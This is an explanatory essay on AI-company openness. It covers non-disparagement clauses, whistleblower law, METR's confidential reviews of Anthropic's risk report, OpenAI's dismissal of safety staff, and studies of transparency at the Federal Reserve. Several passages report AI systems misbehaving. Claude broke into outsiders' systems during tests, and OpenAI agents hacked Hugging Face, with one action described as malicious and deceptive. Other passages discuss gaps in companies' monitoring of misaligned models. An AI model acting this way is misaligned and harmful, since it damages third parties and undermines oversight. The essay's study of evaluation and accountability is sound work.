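Anthropic, like OpenAI, used such terms. Later in 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was confident of this because of private information he couldn't share. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms, would not enforce them against people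 who raised safety concerns, and would let anyone who had signed say so.

Letting signers reveal the clause does a lot of good, even if they still can't criticise the company. Readers can then find out whose silence to disregard and give everyone else's words their normal weight.

There is a reasonable case for letting a company and an employee promise not to criticise each other, if each side can disclose the promise. When they have fallen out, both may prefer to end the dispute without public insults. This doesn't justify making everyone who leaves choose between a secret, lifelong promise not to criticise the company and money they have already earned.

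### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

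- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public and with those bodies as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

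Imagine that Nadia tests whether her company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her managers cut the testing from four weeks to one so that the model can go on sale before a rival's. The company's public safety report calls the testing "extensive". Nadia thinks a week is too short to tell whether the model is dangerous, but no law sets a minimum.

Under the commitment on criticism, Nadia can resign, write that the published results don't support the company's conclusion, and keep her equity. But she can't mention the missing three weeks, the fact that best supports her opinion, because her non-disclosure agreement still covers them.

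The anonymous channel would let her tell the board about the schedule while keeping her job. But if only five people knew that the testing had lasted a week, her managers could probably guess who had complained. An independent organisation could ask for the test records, so that the complaint no longer depended on her word. It could also tell her if she was wrong, perhaps because the team had automated most of the work and one week was now enough.

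Under the commitment to open criticism, Nadia could speak publicly without resigning, but she could mention the schedule only if it was not a trade secret. The company might say that it was, since a rival could use it to predict the next release. The letter asked companies to protect trade secrets "appropriately" but did not say who should decide what counts as one.

If the board and the regulators ignored Nadia, the last commitment would let her publish the schedule. Specialists elsewhere could then compare it with the time similar tests had taken. This commitment would do the most to help outsiders correct a mistake, but it is also the hardest for a company to make. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected that disclosing confidential information from AI laboratories could be dangerous even when people meant well, and that the letter would leave too much to each employee's judgement. Nadia's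 schedule would not help anyone build a weapon, but a less careful colleague might publish the test questions and the model's answers.

The letter's signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. Under this commitment, Nadia could go straight to the public if the company had no such process. This gives companies that dislike leaks a reason to create one.

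### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

The terms of DeepMind's British contracts became widely known because an employee broke them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who used AI to reduce electricity consumption, objected to Google's military contracts and its supply of cloud computing to Israel. She first tried to raise this inside the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting. Liguori then shared news articles about the contract in internal channels, and says the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

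She resigned on 20 October 2026 and criticised Google in an interview with the BBC, although her contract barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that the risk of a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was different.

Her former colleagues checked their own contracts, and many found the same restriction. On 3 November, the *Washington Post* reported on the dispute after reviewing a contract and interviewing two current employees. The employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reports that dozens of staff had joined a discussion of the clause on an internal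 platform, where some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff were evidently willing to mock their employer in front of each other, but the clause made them careful outside the company.

Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, notes doubts about whether Google would try to enforce the restriction and whether the law would allow it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee's answer to such doubts: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

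The employee was describing a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because they have seen others punished or threatened for speaking. A clause can have this effect even if no judge would uphold it. An engineer who expects to win a lawsuit still has to pay a lawyer and wait for the result, and could avoid both by saying nothing.

A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. A spokesperson said that new contracts no longer applied the ban after employment ended, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The spokesperson also said that Google had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

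Both concessions apply only to people who have left, so they don't help someone who wants to warn the public and keep their job. Staff with older contracts have only an executive's assurance, which a later executive might withdraw, and they want Google to delete the clause. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. By 1 December, the company was considering changing the older contracts too, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

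It is hard to tell how much the clause kept from the public. The *Washington Post* observed that few people at Google had joined the calls to slow AI development, which came mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The clause may be part of the reason. But Neel Nanda publicly estimated the extinction risk while working at DeepMind. The clause may still have stopped staff from connecting such forecasts to Google's decisions, since a forecast about AI in general does not criticise the company. A better test would be to compare British staff with colleagues elsewhere whose contracts lack the clause, or to check whether people on the new contracts speak more freely once they leave.

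The dispute became entangled with a union campaign. DeepMind's British workers had voted to unionise in May 2026, mainly over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says the ballot would cover roughly 1,000 people, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. The ballot had not taken place by the start of December.

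A victory would not necessarily remove the clause. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let armies automate killing. That right could change what DeepMind's researchers work on more directly than freedom to criticise would. But the company argues that it would have to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to include more. The union's influence over contracts and projects would therefore depend largely on how much Google feared losing researchers it could not easily replace.

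### What whistleblower laws cover

Laws can override contracts like these, but only for certain people, subjects and listeners. The table compares three laws with a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025.

| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Does it protect going public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues able to investigate | No |
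| EU Whistleblower Directive, as it applies to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the competent authorities | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including after they leave | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator | Yes, under stricter conditions |
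| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, certain security flaws, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | No |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies may not use a contract to stop a protected employee from making a covered report. Large companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

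Nadia would qualify because she tests for this kind of risk. Her case would be strongest if the company's published safety framework had promised four weeks of testing, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Without such a promise, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the shorter test created a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 would not protect a colleague in sales who came across the same schedule, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect that colleague for reporting a suspected breach of the law.

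In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Nadia could argue that one week of testing did not meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models. She could report this to her employer or to an authority. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. If an authority took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, she could tell the public. She could go public at once if she had reasonable grounds to believe there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

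British law suits a worried safety researcher like Nadia better in one respect, because she would not have to identify a broken rule. She would need to reasonably believe that someone's health or safety was likely to be in danger and that reporting it was in the public interest. Any contract term, including DeepMind's lifelong clause, is void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. To be protected if she went to a newspaper, though, she would usually need to have told her employer or a regulator first, or reasonably expect her employer to punish her or hide the evidence. She also could not do it for personal gain, and a tribunal would have to find her decision reasonable.

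A protected disclosure must also contain information, so "The company tested this model for one week" could qualify, but "the people who run this company are reckless" probably would not. Radar Digital warns that British law does not automatically protect all public criticism. DeepMind's staff therefore had good reason to want the clause deleted, even though part of it was already unenforceable.

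The American bill would let Nadia report the shortened test as a failure to deal with a danger, whether or not the company had broken a law. She could take it to a member of Congress, and no employment contract could waive her rights. If the company dismissed her for reporting it, she could seek reinstatement and double her lost pay. The bill would not protect her if she posted the same facts on LessWrong.

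### Warnings to officials and public arguments

Reporting to an authority has advantages in a case like Nadia's. Officials can demand the test records, which a journalist can't do, and they can keep dangerous details private. But a state attorney general's office may have nobody who knows how long a test for biological weapons should take. A public post would reach specialists who do, including some who might show that Nadia was mistaken.

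Whistleblower laws would also rarely protect people who publish doubts about research ideas, even though such doubts could change what others choose to study. A researcher who thinks her company's whole approach to alignment will fail may have no breach to report and no specific danger to describe. The researcher who confided such doubts to Wei Dai was in roughly this position.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 was also mainly about a general danger, and politicians took it seriously without requiring him to show that Anthropic had broken a law. New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, while the council considered a set of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin had also urged other AI whistleblowers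 to come forward. Lawmakers at a public hearing can ask a critic and a company the same questions, and outsiders can compare the answers. But Coxon, like Liguori, had resigned before he spoke, and a council invitation does not protect the job of an employee who wants to stay.

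## Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Employees who see worrying evidence inside an AI company may have to risk their jobs to tell anyone outside. Confidential review is an alternative in which an outside evaluator can read the private evidence and publish a judgement about it. Nobody has to break a contract, but readers must trust the evaluator about any evidence that stays secret.

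METR had earlier said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". By autumn 2026, companies were offering it much more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received such access to Anthropic's internal systems.

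### What a company and an evaluator have to agree

An evaluator's access determines which mistakes it can find. An evaluator that sees only a company's written argument can notice bad reasoning but will probably miss a fact the company left out. METR had much more access in its early 2026 pilot, the source of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

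Even a review of a written argument can correct errors. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the case was a small internal survey about how staff used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. It recommended the first to readers, which let them see the original's errors.

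Companies can also find mistakes while preparing for a review. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set, which it noticed in August while assembling transcripts for METR. That set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

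Evaluators and companies must also agree on who controls the text. Some companies had previously required METR to submit certain reports for approval. In the pilot, companies received a draft a week before publication and could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, but they could not veto the report. METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of such information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked METR's private report on it.

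METR also chose to withhold some criticism. It omitted some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to dispute. One reader of the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

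Redactions do less damage if the evaluator can describe them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* in March, it read five passages missing from the public version and commented on Anthropic's reasons for removing them. In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers weren't told where some interesting supporting details had been removed.

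METR does not take payment from companies for these assessments. This removes one reason to please them, but a company can still refuse to give METR access for future assessments.

The terms of four METR projects in 2026 differed considerably. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in MIRI's chat-room debates and now works at METR, investigated an incident at OpenAI with two others (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of the other projects concerned Anthropic: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

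| Project | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could do to the text | What readers learned about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March | Internal models and a wide range of non-public information | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw silently | Only those METR thought highly relevant |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, August | Records of one incident, over six days on the premises | Redact | No important ones, except where the report noted them |
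| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal version of one report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | There were none |
| METR on Anthropic, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence |

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published the report on 14 August. It ran to 186 pages and covered the company's models up to 15 July, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). One part dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

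Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model in every situation, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned only in some situations, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

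METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This matters when applying the verdict to a later model. If a model is safe because its developers trained it well and watch it closely, its successor may be safe for the same reasons, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model needs a new argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review in a heading as METR questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. That is accurate, but someone who read only the heading would not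 know how soon the verdict might stop applying to new models.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest benefit of confidential review in the October case, because public readers could have studied all 186 pages and still overestimated the monitoring.

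Readers still can't find out how many examples there were, what the monitors missed, or whether Anthropic has since fixed the problem. They also can't judge whether the examples justified METR's opinion. Another specialist might have thought them trivial, or much worse than METR did. Anthropic could have withheld them for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they kept all their conclusions and made only minor changes after its comments. The examples themselves remained private, though readers can easily take "no redactions" to mean that nothing was withheld. The reviewers presumably did not describe the examples in the draft in a way that Anthropic wanted to remove.

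The reviewers also had less access than the news from Anthropic that month might suggest. They had started before Anthropic's new arrangement and saw only the internal report. They could tell readers that Anthropic's public case looked stronger than its private one, but they could not inspect the monitoring system to check whether the private case was complete.

### A speed-up of 1.97

In November, METR published two documents based on its greater access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

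Part of the difference came from how Anthropic had described one estimate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

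The public statement was honest, because it matched Anthropic's best guess. It was less candid than the private one, because a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and so couldn't tell how close Anthropic was to a doubling. Readers learned the number about three months later, and only because an outsider had read the private version and could publish the comparison.

In the November assessment, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would lose business by helping a rival, and doing so might also bring more dangerous systems sooner, so the explanation covers both trade secrets and information hazards.

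METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

They can't fill those gaps by assuming METR is honest. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it, so two honest evaluators could have reached different conclusions from the same documents. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making more secrets public, although Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with them.

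### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day.

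OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators wrote in their introduction, reprinted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, that they did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

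The investigators first had two days on the premises. That was not enough time, so OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Readers on LessWrong argued about these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One objected that OpenAI had allowed the investigators to answer only seven specific questions, none of them about whether the episode was part of a broader pattern. Another thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR back. This reader wanted investigators to have the sort of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates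 American plane crashes. Others were glad to have more than OpenAI's own account, and one of the site's editors hoped for similar but more thorough investigations in the future.

The limits on dates and questions seem more serious than the power to redact. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but that assurance covers only what they were there to investigate. OpenAI would not have needed to redact evidence from 14 July, even if it would have changed a reader's view of the whole episode, because the investigation never covered it.

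The investigators had far too much material to read themselves in the time, so they used AI. They took no payment, but one LessWrong reader noted that they had used roughly $400,000 worth of AI at OpenAI's expense. They relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. Readers asked whether OpenAI had forbidden the use of other companies' models, and the report left this unclear. One AI summary failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, which the investigators found and disclosed in a footnote.

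### Trusting the evaluator's judgement

A month after the investigation, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If they can read the evidence, they can form their own view.

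Cotra thought publishing the evidence would benefit AI companies too. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which are often too vague for them to copy the methods. Publication would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from building AI quickly. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from one that a company had chosen for being friendly.

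She conceded that full transparency was impossible. The OpenAI report, for example, included an appendix on methods but omitted the investigators' code and the instructions they gave to their AI models. She still thought a careful reader could interpret that incident about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment that METR published about six weeks later could not do the same, because most of the best evidence was missing.

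METR had much more access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which suggests that a company may show an evaluator more if it knows most of the material can stay secret. If evaluators had refused to review anything they couldn't publish, they might never have learned of the 1.97 figure. But an evaluator that agrees to very broad redactions asks the public to rely on its reputation.

Gyges thought METR's reputation was not strong enough to be relied on in this way. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some company staff. In Gyges's view, METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government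 supervisor.

The strongest of these objections is that companies can revoke an evaluator's access, because this would apply equally to a large evaluator with no social ties to the industry. METR's social ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic bluntly. But METR admitted that it chose some of its criticisms with relationships in mind, and outsiders can't see what it would have written otherwise.

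### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees to tell it where to look. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 1 October 2026 cited in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

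OpenAI said at the time that the people it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *The Information* had published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and the three denied leaking concerns about this to the publication. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

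Each of them also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.
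- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. According to Chan, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

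Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information, but they disagree about whether the accusation was fair and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. Outsiders have no investigation report, written policy or message to METR to judge by.

The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may describe the same conduct. Suppose he gave METR a document he thought it needed, and OpenAI thought he should have asked first. His statement that OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR could then be true, and so could OpenAI's statement that he had broken a rule about sensitive information. Whether OpenAI treated him fairly would depend on what it had told him he could share. This is only one possibility, and the accusation about the email appears to be separate.

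### Whether the dismissals silenced others

The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, without being told why. If so, this is a chilling effect like the one DeepMind's staff described, but it doesn't depend on a contract clause.

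The claim is plausible, and the three were well placed to hear from worried colleagues. They also had an obvious interest in making the dismissals look harmful to safety. Neither they nor OpenAI published figures on whether staff had become more reluctant to raise concerns. The argument inside OpenAI after the dismissals suggests that some people were still willing to talk to each other, but they may not have been willing to answer an evaluator's questions.

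The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Suppose an engineer named Priya becomes METR's next contact, and METR asks her twenty questions during a short visit. She is sure she may answer fifteen, but the other five concern a monitoring system that OpenAI has never described publicly. She might have answered all twenty before the dismissals, but now she sends those five to the legal department, and METR leaves before the lawyers reply. Although she has followed the rules and nobody has threatened her, METR learns less about the monitoring than it otherwise might have.

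Priya's caution would be reasonable, because OpenAI has not explained what the three did wrong. If it had said, for example, that Korbak had shared a particular type of document without approval, she would know to avoid that and could speak freely about the rest. OpenAI may have said so little for legal reasons or to protect the privacy of those involved. But a vague prohibition is still likely to silence more people than a precise one, because each employee has to guess what it covers.

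Charnock and colleagues worried that employees might move sensitive discussions out of an embedded evaluator's sight. They mainly had in mind staff who wanted to hide something from the evaluator. The OpenAI case adds staff who would like the evaluator to know but fear what their employer will do. The evaluator would have trouble telling the two groups apart, because it would hear nothing from either.

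The dismissals might also influence research direction. Balesni's work required him to exchange information with other companies, as would any similar project on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. A researcher who wants a safer career at OpenAI could choose a problem that involves no outsiders. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and such choices would take months to appear in published work.

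There is later evidence about the letter's other fear. By December, OpenAI was among six companies that had agreed to hire outside auditors, so it had not abandoned outside review altogether. The agreement doesn't show that OpenAI will choose METR, that it will give an auditor as much access as the three wanted, or whether its employees feel free to talk. OpenAI could help answer the question about employees by letting an outside organisation survey its safety staff anonymously every few months. It could also publish how many concerns they raise and how long evaluators wait for answers.

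### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The plan implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

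These auditors will need answers to the questions that METR has had to negotiate with each company separately. An auditor that can examine only the dates and questions a company selects may write an accurate report about a minor part of a problem. It would help if the contract let the auditor follow evidence beyond the original subject, or at least say publicly that the company had refused to allow it.

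The contract also has to specify who decides on redactions. The company usually knows best which details would help a competitor, but it may also want to hide details that would embarrass it. The auditor could publish a description of each important redaction, as METR tried to do in November, and show the full text to a second auditor or a government official who can keep it secret. If the company ends the audit early, the auditor should be free to say so, which METR's pilot did not require. Otherwise the company could quietly replace an auditor that finds something bad, and its promise to hire one would mean much less.

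Employees would need written permission to answer an auditor's questions. The company could list the few subjects that require approval, name someone who must reply within a day or two, and promise not to punish an employee for an honest mistake about what the list covers. Under such a rule, people outside the dispute could have checked Korbak's messages against the list. The rule would have protected him if his account is right, and supported OpenAI if he had ignored a clear limit.

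Companies are right to worry about security, especially if one auditor holds secrets from several rivals. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its system that it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. An auditor can lower the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises and taking no copies away, though it then depends on the company to preserve the evidence.

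The auditors will also need something definite to check. Cotra thought companies' current claims about losing control of AI were too vague to verify cleanly, and that evaluators should first produce better evidence about the risk. For instance, an auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models without learning whether the monitoring would catch a dangerous one. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. Some companies may therefore settle what their auditors can see and publish before they know which standards they will have to meet.

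## Measured effects of openness in other fields

The AI safety cases have no comparison groups. Nobody can observe what OpenAI's staff would have told METR if the company had not dismissed three of their colleagues, or what MIRI would have found if it had published its main project. Researchers have had better opportunities to make comparisons in other fields. The rules on openness changed abruptly at the US central bank, in mouse genetics and at the US patent office, and the changes affected some people much more than others. In a programming contest, two business-school researchers wrote the rules and randomly assigned people to open and closed groups.

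### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, part of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), sets interest rates for the United States. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and also typed and kept nearly word-for-word transcripts. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes, and most did not learn of the transcripts until October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later to publish all future ones after five years.

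Economists can compare what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected publication. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that members could not test half-formed ideas if the public would soon read them. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee were franker in private discussions than in their votes. In *The FOMC*, Ellen Meade studied the meeting transcripts and found an official dissent rate of 7.5%, while the rate of disagreement in discussions of the short-term interest rate was around 30%. Anyone who saw only the votes would have missed most of the disagreement, and a joint statement by AI scientists may hide disagreement in the same way.

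In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether publication made members keep more of this disagreement to themselves. They modelled a committee member who cares what outsiders think of their expertise, then compared what members said before and after the change. They found that members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed around 1993. If the economy became easier to interpret, members might have disagreed less anyway. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore also compares newer members with veterans. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more, whereas a recession gives both groups something new to discuss. Economists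 call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993 for up to four years on either side of the change. Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. The economists counted words, numbers, questions and separate statements, and estimated what each person talked about using software that groups related words into topics. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993.

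| Measure | Change for the average member | Extra change for a newer member, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Words spoken, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
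| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

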